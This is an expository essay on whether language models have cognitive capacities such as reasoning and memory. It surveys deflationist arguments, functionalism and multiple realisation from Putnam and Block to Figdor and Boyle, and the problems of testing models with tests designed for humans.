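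In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) recounts that models still gave this answer when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash, or emphasised that the surgeon was male.

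Grzankowski and colleagues compare language models' mistake on the altered surgeon riddle to one that people make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", forgetting that it was Noah, and we do not conclude that they cannot reason. The comparison is fair but limited, because people may be less likely than the models to get the altered riddle wrong, as Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge.

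Failure on a task is weaker evidence that a system lacks a capacity if systems with that capacity would often fail too. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model can reason about a type of problem and that it only matches patterns, and that a reasoner would fail a certain altered problem 10 per cent of the time and a pattern matcher 70 per cent. If the model fails, the probability that it can reason drops from 50 per cent to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5 per cent. But if some unrelated difficulty would make even a reasoner fail 60 per cent of the time, the probability only drops to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46 per cent. Success on a famous riddle is also weak evidence of reasoning if both kinds of system would nearly always pass.

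In one much-quoted failure, language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a limitation of perception, not of thought. The surgeon riddle is better evidence for the sceptic, because the altered facts are in plain words.

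### Text as a record of other people's thought

A different deflationary argument explains why language models seem intelligent when they succeed. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares them with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and leaves a lot out. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of text and lets people reorganise it in new ways. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the judgements of the workers who rated the model's answers.

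On this view, the intelligence we detect in the answers is real but belongs to other people. Markets and states can also seem like agents, and storytellers have long used invented characters to pass on information. Farrell and colleagues compare chatbots to such characters, including Peter Rabbit. They say that real agents perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence accumulates, and set themselves new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do this in principle, but argue that making language models larger will not produce such a system. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on this work, calls it a "category error" to expect language models to turn into agents with motives of their own.

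The comparison helps explain where a model's knowledge comes from, but it does not show that the model has no cognition, because people also get most of what they know from others. A doctor who diagnoses a rare disease from textbook knowledge relies on other people's discoveries and is still reasoning about the patient. Farrell and colleagues' conclusion that language models are only a cultural technology also depends on their claim that models lack the abilities of real agents. That claim can be tested, and it now looks partly out of date. An AI agent that investigates a software crash acts on files, forms an explanation and revises it when a test fails, although it still gets most of its goals from people.

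### The intractability argument

One deflationary argument is mathematical. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build a system with human-like cognition by training it on data. She has perfect data and can use any learning method that anyone could devise. They argue that her task would still be intractable, meaning possible in principle but infeasibly slow. If they are right, today's models have not learned human-like cognition.

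Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the formal problem. The data are pairs of situations and behaviours, sampled from a distribution D. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of behaviours that suit s. The fraction |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| is the probability of choosing a suitable behaviour at random. If 5 out of 100 behaviours suit a situation, this probability is 5 per cent. The program only has to beat that probability by a margin ε(n) that does not shrink too fast as n, the size of the problem, grows. Dr Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with a reasonable probability. These requirements are very low, so a proof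 that she cannot meet them would be impressive.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already know to be intractable. The data are strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does appreciably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, she could run it on these data. If it found a program that beat guessing, the first possibility would be true, and otherwise the second. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem, so it cannot exist.

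Guerzhoy objects that D changes meaning during the argument. At first it is the distribution of situations and human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones produced by cryptographic functions designed to be hard to reverse. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on those. The proof shows that no method learns everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

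This reasoning is flawed because it would also rule out simpler tasks that computers can learn. It implies that no computer could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks do this well, or even to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Human behaviour has much structure that a learner can exploit. For instance, someone predicting a chess player's next move can ignore all the illegal ones.

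Anyone repairing the proof would first have to define human-like behaviour mathematically. They could then try to show that some of this behaviour is too hard to learn, perhaps because people can carry out complicated algorithms. But people usually need pen and paper for that, and learning becomes easier if the data include their written steps. The proof would also have to account for learning methods that are especially suited to certain kinds of data, as convolutional networks are to photographs.

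Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like cognition is learnable, so that question remains open. But the intractability argument fails as it stands. Even a successful version would concern only human-like behaviour across all situations. A system could fall far short of that and still remember, learn or reason, so the argument would not show that language models lack cognition altogether.

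### Which debunking arguments work

Grzankowski and colleagues take a middle position between the Whole Hog argument and deflationism. They examine arguments that use a model's training or inner workings to debunk its apparent mental states. According to some of these arguments, mental states are superfluous because we can already explain the behaviour without them. Such an argument works only if the debunking explanation is better than the mental one and competes with it, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second.

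The reply "It's just matrix multiplication" usually fails the first requirement. We can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing their neurons or by saying that they were thirsty, and most people accept both explanations. The reply "It's just predicting the next token" has the same problem. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is ..." requires predicting a token, but it is also a simple exercise in logic. A model might have memorised this example, but the training objective doesn't prevent it from learning to draw such inferences in new cases.

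These explanations also tend to fail the second requirement, because they are uninformative. Matrix multiplication would explain any output, so it does not predict which tasks a model will get right. Suppose a model passes a Sally-Anne test, in which it has to say where Sally will look for an object that Anne moved while Sally was away. If we credit the model with theory of mind, we can predict that it will succeed on other false-belief tasks. The mental explanation is riskier and more useful, and we can abandon it if those predictions fail.

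Other debunking arguments claim that a system must have a certain history or a body to have mental states. The critic then has to show that the requirement is genuine and that language models do not meet it. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's text could not reflect any representation of the reader's state of mind, because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. But Grzankowski and colleagues think it plausible that models learn to represent people's mental states when developers train them on human preferences.

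Debunking works against reports of experience. A model trained on countless human descriptions of pain would produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything, so its reports are poor evidence that it feels pain. Reasoning is different, because a correct solution to a new problem is more than a description of reasoning, and something had to produce that solution.

Deflationists can discount what language models say about their experiences and treat failures on altered problems as evidence against particular capacities. But neither the training objective nor the arithmetic inside the network shows that models have no cognition at all.

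Grzankowski and colleagues favour "modest inflationism". They treat people's readiness to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models as evidence that the models have these states, though other findings can overturn it. They apply this view only to undemanding states, such as belief understood roughly as Fodor does, as an internal state that has a certain content and plays the right part in causing behaviour. They are much more cautious about consciousness, which they think requires more.

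An obvious objection is that models trivially have beliefs if our definition of belief is weak enough. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that Fodor's conditions pick out a real kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to establish from behaviour, because we would also have to examine a model's internals to find out whether it has states with the right content and causes.

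### What the results of 2026 change

The surgeon riddle and the miscounted letters date from 2024. Since then, AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so a sceptic can no longer rely on failures on simple tasks alone.

Nobody had written these proofs down before, so the systems could not have retrieved them. The systems relied on earlier mathematics, as every mathematician does. A sceptic could still call this interpolation, because the training data contain many similar proofs. But if interpolation can solve problems that defeated the experts, calling the systems' work interpolation is no longer a reason to deny that it is reasoning.

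The best deflationary reply is that mathematics suits machines unusually well. A system can generate many attempts and use a checker to reject the bad ones, so it may need less insight than a person would. But there are far too many possible proofs to try at random, so something must make the system more likely to generate promising ones. A capacity for reasoning is a plausible explanation.

Researchers can also test for extrapolation directly, by controlling a model's training data. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. Grammar is a narrow ability, but the result shows that at least some language models can handle kinds of sentences that were not in their training data.

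Agents can also keep working on a task for much longer than before. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which models succeed half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, this was about an hour in March 2025 and has risen steeply since. To complete long tasks, an agent probably has to keep track of what it has done and recover from mistakes, so Newport's complaint that ChatGPT keeps no model of its surroundings does not fit these systems well.

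However, in 2026 Millière and Buckner still described the success of language models as often brittle. Farrell and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Developers design the models to reproduce the probabilities of text on average, so the models tend to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones.

A model might therefore solve a hard problem of a familiar kind but fail an easy one of an unfamiliar kind. This unevenness counts more against the claim that language models match humans than against the claim that they can reason at all.

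Deflationists would do better to argue that language models depend much more than people do on problems being familiar and on having an automatic checker. Researchers could test this by giving models and people the same problems, and separately varying how familiar the problems are and whether a checker is available.

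## How alike two systems must be to share a cognitive capacity

A person and a language model may solve the same problem in very different ways. Whether they are using the same capacity depends on how similar two systems must be to share one, and in what respects. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, when the usual example was an octopus rather than a computer.

### Putnam's octopus

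The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) against the theory that mental states are physical and chemical states of the brain. His main example is pain, but hunger or memory would work equally well, because the theory is supposed to cover every psychological state.

If pain is a brain state, some physical condition must occur in the brain of every creature in pain, whether it is a mammal, a reptile, an octopus or an alien, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam admits that such a condition might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells but developed almost identical structures, so brains might have converged too. But the theory has to be right about every psychological state, so it fails if mammals and octopuses share even one, such as hunger, that is physically different in each. Its defenders could call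 "the mammal condition or the octopus condition" a single state, but Putnam sees no reason to take that seriously.

Putnam proposed that mental states are functional states, which we define by how they relate to inputs, outputs and each other. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

| Coin | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
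| Nickel (5 cents) | Give nothing, go to state 2 | Give a Coke, go to state 1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | Give a Coke, stay in state 1 | Give a Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

State 2 is in effect a memory that someone has already paid five cents. The table doesn't specify whether this state is a raised lever or an electrical charge, and any machine that follows the table has it. Physically different things can therefore have the same functional state, which philosophers call multiple realisation.

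Putnam hypothesises that a creature capable of pain follows a much larger table, with probabilities instead of certainties. Since everything follows some table, he also requires the creature to have something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage. To rule out swarms of bees, he adds that no part of the creature may have the same kind of organisation on its own.

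Block points out that a difference in material is not enough for this argument. Objects made of wood, metal and glass can have the same temperature, and they then share a physical property, the average kinetic energy of their molecules. Functionalists have to claim that no comparable physical property is common to all the things that could follow a given table, and only to them. Such a property is hard to think of, at least for Coke machines.

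### Too strict or too loose

Block calls a theory chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that have them, and liberal if it ascribes them to things that don't. He accepts that the brain-state theory is chauvinist, but argues that functionalism is liberal.

Suppose our theory is that skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A functional definition keeps the terms for the skin damage, the cry and the wrinkled brow, but replaces "pain" and "worry" with "a first state" and "a second state". It would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a recorded "Ouch" that satisfies this definition, and Block thinks the machine would obviously not be in pain.

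A more detailed table may not solve the problem. Block imagines a human body with a crowd of tiny men in its head instead of a brain. Each man has one job, such as pressing a button and changing the card on a noticeboard whenever the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on. Together they make the body behave just as a particular person would. Block thinks this system probably has no mind. Like the Chinese Room, the example relies on our intuitions about a very strange system, and a functionalist could accept that the system has a mind.

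We could avoid liberalism by taking the details of our definition from scientific psychology instead of common sense, but Block argues that this leads back to chauvinism. For example, people tend to recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. If memory had to work as human memory does, a creature that recalled every item equally well would have no memory. Describing inputs and outputs in human terms causes a similar problem. Block's sample theory mentions light entering the left eye and a movement of the left big toe, so it couldn't apply to an octopus, which has no toes.

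Block concludes that no version of functionalism can avoid both faults. He is right that correcting one tends to produce the other, but some definitions in between may work reasonably well for a particular capacity.

### Memory at three levels of detail

Memory is a good test case. Figdor (2023), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, quotes a loose definition from the biologists František Baluška and Michael Levin, who define memory as a change in a system's internal structure that results from experience, is specific to the stimulus, and alters how the system later responds. An intermediate definition could require the system to keep information about a particular occasion, in parts that it can use separately and combine with other information. A strict definition could also require it to do this with a hippocampus like ours.

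The verdicts below are inferences from these definitions.

| Definition of memory | Thermostat | Lookup-table machine | Slime mould | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate | No | No | No evidence | Yes |
| Strict | No | No | No | No |

The thermostat meets the loose definition only if the position of its switch, which depends partly on past temperatures, counts as internal structure. The lookup-table machine uses its record of the conversation only as a whole, so it never combines one fact from the record with another. The quinine retained by the slime mould changes how the mould crosses the next bridge, but nothing suggests that the mould has a record of any particular crossing. The agent can keep a note that deleting a certain file made a program crash, and later combine this with the result of a different test.

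The strict definition also excludes scrub jays and octopuses, so anyone who favours it has to explain why a hippocampus is essential to memory. The intermediate definition includes the jays and the agent but not the thermostat. A good reason to adopt it is that it supports predictions. A system that meets it should be able to use an old fact for a purpose it did not have when it stored the fact, which we can expect of a jay or an agent but not of a thermostat. This is a better reason than the definition's agreement with what most people would expect, which isn't enough because people with other expectations could choose another definition in the same way.

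Two systems can share a capacity without sharing what it has produced. Block imagines a newly made, cell-for-cell duplicate of someone who remembers his bar mitzvah. The duplicate cannot remember the bar mitzvah, because he never had one, though he could presumably form memories from then on. Similarly, if a developer pasted someone else's conversation into a model's input, the model might describe the conversation as its own. That mistake would not show that the model lacked a capacity for memory.

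### Comparing minds coarsely and brains finely

The best-known objection to multiple realisation is that it depends on an unfair comparison. Bechtel and Mundale argue in *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999) that philosophers use a broad-grained criterion to say that two psychological states are the same and a fine-grained one to say that two brain states differ. We call a person and an octopus "hungry" even though one goes to the fridge and the other hunts crabs, but we examine their brains closely and find them different. We would find differences in their hunger too if we examined it that closely. We could also describe their brains as loosely as we describe their hunger, and say that both are networks of neurons.

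Bechtel and Mundale also point out that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what the areas do and by comparing species. This would be a strange method if each species produced the same psychological state in its own unrelated way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* lists later critics, including Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro (2016), who doubt that multiple realisation is as widespread as philosophers assumed. Figdor observes that people still argue that it exists in real creatures mainly from intuition and analogy.

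*Testing Multiple Realizability* argues that Bechtel and Mundale use the wrong evidence. They rely on homologous brain structures, which we would expect to be similar because species inherit them from a common ancestor. Traits that evolved independently would be a better test. The octopus is useful because its large brain evolved separately from ours.

Another difficulty is that nobody has explained what it would mean to compare psychological properties and brain properties at the same level of detail. The blog post *What is “the grain problem”?* notes that we can easily list psychological properties in order of increasing detail, such as vision, colour vision and colour vision based on three types of receptor. The matching list of brain properties is much less clear.

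The objection is a useful warning when comparing animals, since finding some difference between two brains proves very little. It has less force when comparing brains with machines, because a computer chip and a brain have almost nothing in common physically, however loosely we describe them. We could call both "a network of units whose connections change with experience", but this describes how the parts work together, which is the kind of description functionalists want.

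Computers cannot be used to prove that memory is multiply realised, because sceptics deny that computers have memory in the relevant sense. Figdor distinguishes multiple realisation, which concerns actual cases, from multiple realisability, which also covers possible ones. The cognition thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it requires only multiple realisability. Actual cases would still be the best evidence for the thesis.

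### Figdor's three schemes

Part of the dispute comes from people using different concepts of cognition. Figdor describes three conceptual schemes, each with its own standard for how alike two systems must be to share a cognitive capacity.

The **human scheme** defines every capacity by its human version. Endel Tulving, who introduced the modern concept of episodic memory, held that it requires an awareness of reliving the past that only humans have. On this scheme, scrub jays can have at most "episodic-like" memory. Figdor points out that we do not treat perception this way, since we say that an animal whose eyes differ from ours has vision rather than "proto-vision".

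The **cybernetic scheme** treats cognition as information processing in systems that use feedback to control what they do. It doesn't matter what the system is made of, so plants and machines can qualify. Figdor objects that the scheme is too abstract. It includes memory in Baluška and Levin's loose sense, but no concept of episodic memory that would distinguish a person from a much simpler system. This seems to be a fault of Baluška and Levin's definition, not of the scheme. An engineer can describe memory for particular occasions, as the intermediate definition does, without mentioning what the system is made of.

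The **phylogenetic scheme** comes from evolutionary biology. A bat's wing and a monkey's arm look different and do different things, but biologists regard both as versions of one trait, the forelimb. They call the shared trait a character and each species' version of it a phenotype. On this scheme, human memory would be one phenotype among others, and biologists would have to discover which species share the character. Nicola Clayton and James Russell have taken a step in this direction by suggesting that what matters in reliving an event is having a spatial point of view on it. If so, jays could have real episodic memory in their own way, while the definition would still exclude other animals. The scheme leaves open whether plants have any cognitive characters.

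The phylogenetic scheme does not use humans as the standard and is stricter than the cybernetic scheme, but it does not settle whether AI systems have cognitive capacities. Shared ancestry is not always necessary for sharing a capacity, since communication by sound evolved separately in birds, mammals and amphibians, but a computer program has no place on the tree of life. Figdor leaves open how the phylogenetic and cybernetic schemes are related, because nobody knows which biological details matter to cognition.

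### The human case as a starting point

In *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (2023), the philosopher Alexandria Boyle offers an approach that does extend to machines. Boyle begins with disputes in which both sides have the same evidence, such as whether rats show empathy when they free a trapped companion, sometimes to their own disadvantage. Sceptics say that this is empathy only if the rat is responding to its companion's distress, and that such a rat would move away if that helped its companion more. Optimists reply that people sometimes hug a distressed friend who would rather not be touched, and we still call that empathy. Repeating the experiment would not settle this dispute.

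Boyle suggests asking whether the rat's capacity and ours belong to the same natural kind, meaning a category that scientists need in order to explain and predict things in a particular domain. "Natural" here means "not arbitrary", so a natural kind can include artificial things. A diamond made in a laboratory is still a diamond, for example, so this approach doesn't exclude machines from the start.

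Different domains may need different categories. The bears of the ABC Islands descend from both polar bears and brown bears. Geneticists can be right to count them as polar bears because they can breed with polar bears, and ecologists can also be right not to, because the bears are brown and live as brown bears do.

Boyle uses the philosopher Ingo Brigandt's term "investigative kind" for a group of things that seem to belong together before anyone knows what unites them. For example, people had noticed the big white bears in the Arctic before anyone studied genes or ecosystems. Researchers look for whatever unites the group, and may find one natural kind, several or none. When they study cognition, researchers start with human examples, but those examples do not set conditions that every other case has to meet.

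Boyle applies this to mental simulation, the ability to run through possible events in one's head. Cuttlefish may have something like it, and so may AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by searching through possible moves. Neither has a hippocampus, which is central to simulation in humans, so neither would count by the standards of human neuroscience. But everyone knew this before asking whether cuttlefish or AlphaGo can simulate, so if the question was worth asking, it must have been about a broader category than the human form of simulation.

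The search can also change how we understand human cognition. Psychologists have looked in animals for insight, the sudden solution of a problem after a period of being stuck. Their results and research on people have cast doubt on whether insight is a single process even in humans. Millière and Rathkopf, who apply Boyle's idea to language models, think the search could eventually produce new categories that suit machines better than ours do.

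Boyle admits that it is hard to say in advance which non-human cases a broader category should include. There may also be no single answer to whether an agent has memory. A doctor studying amnesia has little reason to group the agent with human patients, whereas an engineer who wants to know whether it will repeat a failed test has good reason to group it with people who keep track of what they have tried. Someone who wants to know whether the agent *really* has memory, for no particular purpose, may find this unsatisfying, but they would still have to say what follows if the agent does have memory.

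### Pelczar's case for ignoring the wiring

Michael Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that two brains have the same beliefs, desires and intelligence if they would send out the same signals in response to the same incoming signals, whatever happens in between. Most of the other proposals assume that what happens inside a system matters. Pelczar's view is not quite behaviourism, because it implies that a paralysed person who does nothing keeps their beliefs, since their brain would still respond to incoming signals as it did before.

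Pelczar accepts that even a lookup-table machine can think. In his version, an enormous set of spreadsheets controls a human body. Each row matches a pattern of signals from the senses with a pattern of signals to the muscles, and gives the number of the sheet to open next. He holds that if the spreadsheets reproduce a particular person's responses, the machine has that person's beliefs.

He gives two arguments. The first is about causes:

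1. Our cognitive features are those mainly responsible for the behaviour that we take as evidence of a mind.
2. The features mainly responsible for this behaviour are our brains' input-output properties.
3. So our cognitive features are input-output properties.

The second is about evolution. Natural selection shaped brains both for their cognitive abilities and for the useful bodily responses they produce. It favoured one kind of wiring over another mainly because of those responses. Pelczar infers that cognitive abilities are the input-output properties that produce those responses.

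Pelczar answers several objections well. Some critics say that the spreadsheet machine cannot be intelligent because it is so inefficient. He replies that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep a suitable body temperature, yet they still regulate their temperature. Others object that someone wrote down all the machine's possible responses beforehand. He replies that you would still be able to think even if a demon had written down all of your possible responses before you were born.

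The causal argument has a weak second premise. A brain's input-output properties are facts about what it would send out in response to what comes in, and its wiring makes these facts true. When a rat turns left at a junction, we learn less from hearing that it is disposed to turn left when it receives these signals than from hearing that it has stored where the food is. The stored location is a better candidate for the cause. The evolutionary argument has a similar gap, because selection could favour cognition as a way of producing useful responses. Pelczar acknowledges that his opponents can say this, but asks for a reason to think that the inner workings are necessary for cognition.

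A single wrong entry spoils many more sums in the column machine for adding than in the table machine. Nobody could predict this difference from the answers the machines give when both are working properly. If we use cognitive explanations partly to predict how a system will go wrong, its inner workings matter to those explanations.

Pelczar's view is also less liberal about present AI than it sounds. It implies that a system has cognition if its inputs and outputs are suitably like those of a brain that has it, but a chatbot has no counterpart to most of our senses and muscles. Pelczar does not think we can yet judge that existing language models are cognitive agents, though he says we should consider the possibility. He also imagines finding living alien brains, quite unlike any we know, in vats on an abandoned spacecraft. We could not use his theory to work out what kinds of thoughts they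 had, since we have to start from our own case and work outwards. His view therefore ignores the wiring but still applies a human standard to the inputs and outputs, where Block had already found one.

### The cognitivist gambit

In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), Barton and Barrett deny that describing a capacity as computation makes it neutral between species. Defenders of the cognition thesis usually assume that it does. Barton and Barrett accuse comparative psychologists of a "cognitivist gambit", taking everyday ideas about human minds, restating them in computational terms and treating them as scientific. Psychologists who do this assume that cognition works on representations independent of an animal's particular senses and body.

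One account traces the problem of human-centred definitions to early AI. Its pioneers chose tasks that people do, such as algebra and understanding language, and simplified them for machines. Psychologists then looked for the same abilities in animals. Researchers have asked whether crows are "feathered apes", using apes as the standard for crows but never the reverse.

Barton and Barrett argue that bodies are part of cognition, not a nuisance for experimenters to control for. In one classic test, an infant has to find a toy in a new hiding place after finding it several times in an old one. Some babies who fail will pass if experimenters put weights on their arms or stand them up. Neither change should matter if the test simply measures a stable concept in the baby's brain. In another experiment, three primate species watched a conjuror's hand movements, and how well they predicted the outcome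 depended on how opposable their own thumbs were. Barton and Barrett conclude that no cognitive trait is neutral between species, and they reject the functionalist idea that apes and octopuses could share one.

The charge is fair against anyone who treats the computational vocabulary as evidence. Engineers call an agent's stored notes its "memory", but the name doesn't show that the notes work like anyone's memory. But a concept that comes from humans can still apply elsewhere, and many computational descriptions draw little on ideas about human minds. Tero and colleagues' equations for the slime mould, for example, contain only flow, length and conductivity. The experiments with babies are also less decisive than they look, because reaching for a toy takes both an arm and some record of where the toy is. Changing the arm can affect the result even if the record stays the same.

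The cognition thesis is compatible with this criticism because it does not require the same capacities to emerge in every system. Barton and Barrett think that octopuses and bats have their own kinds of cognition, which supports the thesis for animals. Their argument casts doubt on the stronger claim that very different systems share a specific capacity, such as episodic memory. It therefore also casts doubt on the later restatement by Voudouris and colleagues that AI systems may share some basic capacities with people and animals. Defending that restatement would require defining the shared capacity without relying on its human form and showing that the definition helps to predict what both kinds of system do.

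Barton and Barrett hold that even abstract thought in animals is built from systems for sensing and moving. If this were true of all cognition, a model trained only on text would have no cognition. But their evidence comes from animals whose brains evolved to guide bodies, so it cannot show that a system with a different origin needs a body too.

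## What tests built for humans can show about machines

A definition of memory or reasoning that does not depend on its human form is useful only if we can test for the capacity, and psychologists designed most of the available tests for people. These tests rely on facts about people that examiners seldom need to think about. For example, someone who can multiply two six-digit numbers in their head is probably good at arithmetic in general, but we can't infer from a calculator's correct answer that it could solve a word problem. We therefore have to work out separately what a pass or a failure means for a machine.

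### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know of their language, from performance, how they use that knowledge on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf define both without the word "knowledge", because critics might object that only people have knowledge. In their version, performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student who cheats performs well without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics performs badly despite being competent.

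Linguists use the distinction to explain why people struggle with some grammatical sentences. English grammar allows "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but most people lose track of which animal did what. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) treats this as a limit on performance, which explains why such sentences get gradually harder with each added clause. Linguists don't take this difficulty as evidence that English speakers lack the rule for putting one clause inside another.

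Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, readily discounting a model's successes but seldom its failures. Unless there is a reason for the difference, this looks like anthropocentric bias.

### Dogs and Clever Hans

Comparative psychologists have both overestimated and underestimated animals' cognitive capacities. Object permanence is the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. In one test, which Voudouris and colleagues describe, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog that the container is empty. A dog that has followed what happened should look behind the screen. Dogs did not reliably do this, so early researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. Researchers later found that the container had distracted the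 dogs, which tracked it instead of the reward. Several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

People made the opposite mistake with the horse Clever Hans. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse succeeded only when he could see someone who knew the answer. People moved slightly without realising it when Hans reached the right number, and that was his cue to stop tapping.

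Voudouris and colleagues find similar cases in AI. Language models have struggled to add large numbers, partly for the same reason they miscounted the letters in "strawberry". A common number such as 100 may be a single token, which makes a sum like 100100100 + 999999 harder. Models do much better when researchers minimise this problem. Conversely, neural networks can identify objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people, but their accuracy collapses when someone alters the images in ways that people cannot see. They seem to rely mostly on textures and other superficial patterns.

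### Why a competent system might fail

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test always means lacking the competence being tested. A system can also fail because of auxiliary factors, which affect the result but are not part of that competence. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factors in language models.

The first kind consists of extra demands that come with the task. An animal may fail the mirror test for self-recognition because it has no interest in removing the mark the experimenter put on it. Such demands are hard to spot in tests for machines, because something trivial for us may be difficult for a model.

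The second is a limit on how much computing a model does before it answers. Mathematical proofs show that models of the standard design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through the network. Writing out intermediate steps gives them more passes. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. It had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured "glow sticks". Its weights were the same throughout, so the first answer was poor evidence that it could not solve the problem.

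The third is interference between processes inside the network. Researchers have trained small networks on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a 12-hour clock (9 + 5 = 2). Such a network can develop a general method for these sums but still get new ones wrong because the answers it memorised earlier interfere.

### Unfamiliar methods and idealised humans

Even when a model succeeds, people may dismiss its method because it differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method substantially different from ours cannot be general, and so does not amount to real competence. They reply that a network with a general method for addition is competent at it even if people add differently, whereas a table of memorised sums is not. Generality is a sensible test for addition, but for capacities such as memory we first have to decide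 how broadly to define the capacity, and so we again face Block's choice between a definition that is too strict and one that is too loose.

Critics can also overestimate how well humans perform. Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for combining a human-centred definition of a capacity with an exaggerated idea of how well humans meet it. The obvious remedy is to give people the same test. BLiMP is a large collection of pairs of almost identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), individual people choose the official answer about 88.6 per cent of the time. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, scored 81.5 per cent, which is 18.5 points below a perfect score but only about 7 points below people.

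### Asking about grammar

In several disputes from the early 2020s, the results depended on how researchers gave their tests. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 whether various sentences were grammatical. The models did better than chance but not well, tended to answer yes, and often gave different answers to the same question. Jennifer Hu and colleagues later paired the same sentences with minimally different ones and compared the probabilities that models assigned to each. On this measure, models were nearly perfect on most kinds of sentence. The exception was nested clauses, on which people also did little better than chance.

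Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared the two methods across 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. One of their tests used 650 sentence pairs from BLiMP, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the direct version, a model passed if it assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the other version, it was asked which sentence was more grammatical and had to answer 1 or 2, and the experimenters tried both orders. The second version requires a model to be sensitive to grammar and also to interpret a question about it.

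Hu and Frank measured the effect of this extra demand, the demand gap, as a difference in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p. Suppose a small model scores 90 per cent on the direct test and 60 per cent on the question. Its demand gap is ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.6/0.4) = 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79. If a large model scores 95 and 90 per cent, its gap is 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74.

Models generally did better on the direct test, and the gap tended to shrink as they got larger. For grammar, the evidence that the gap shrank was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and two of the five model families were barely above chance at any size when asked the question. The pattern was clearer when the task was to predict the last word of a passage. So a researcher who only asked questions could easily underestimate a small model, and might also think a larger model had suddenly acquired an ability that the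 small one already had.

Dentella and colleagues object that nobody can measure such probabilities in a person, and that grammaticality is absolute, not a comparison between two sentences. This is a good reason not to treat the direct scores as equivalent to human judgements. But if a model consistently assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in carefully matched pairs, it must be sensitive to something that distinguishes them. It may still be unable to say which sentence is wrong, which also matters for uses such as proofreading.

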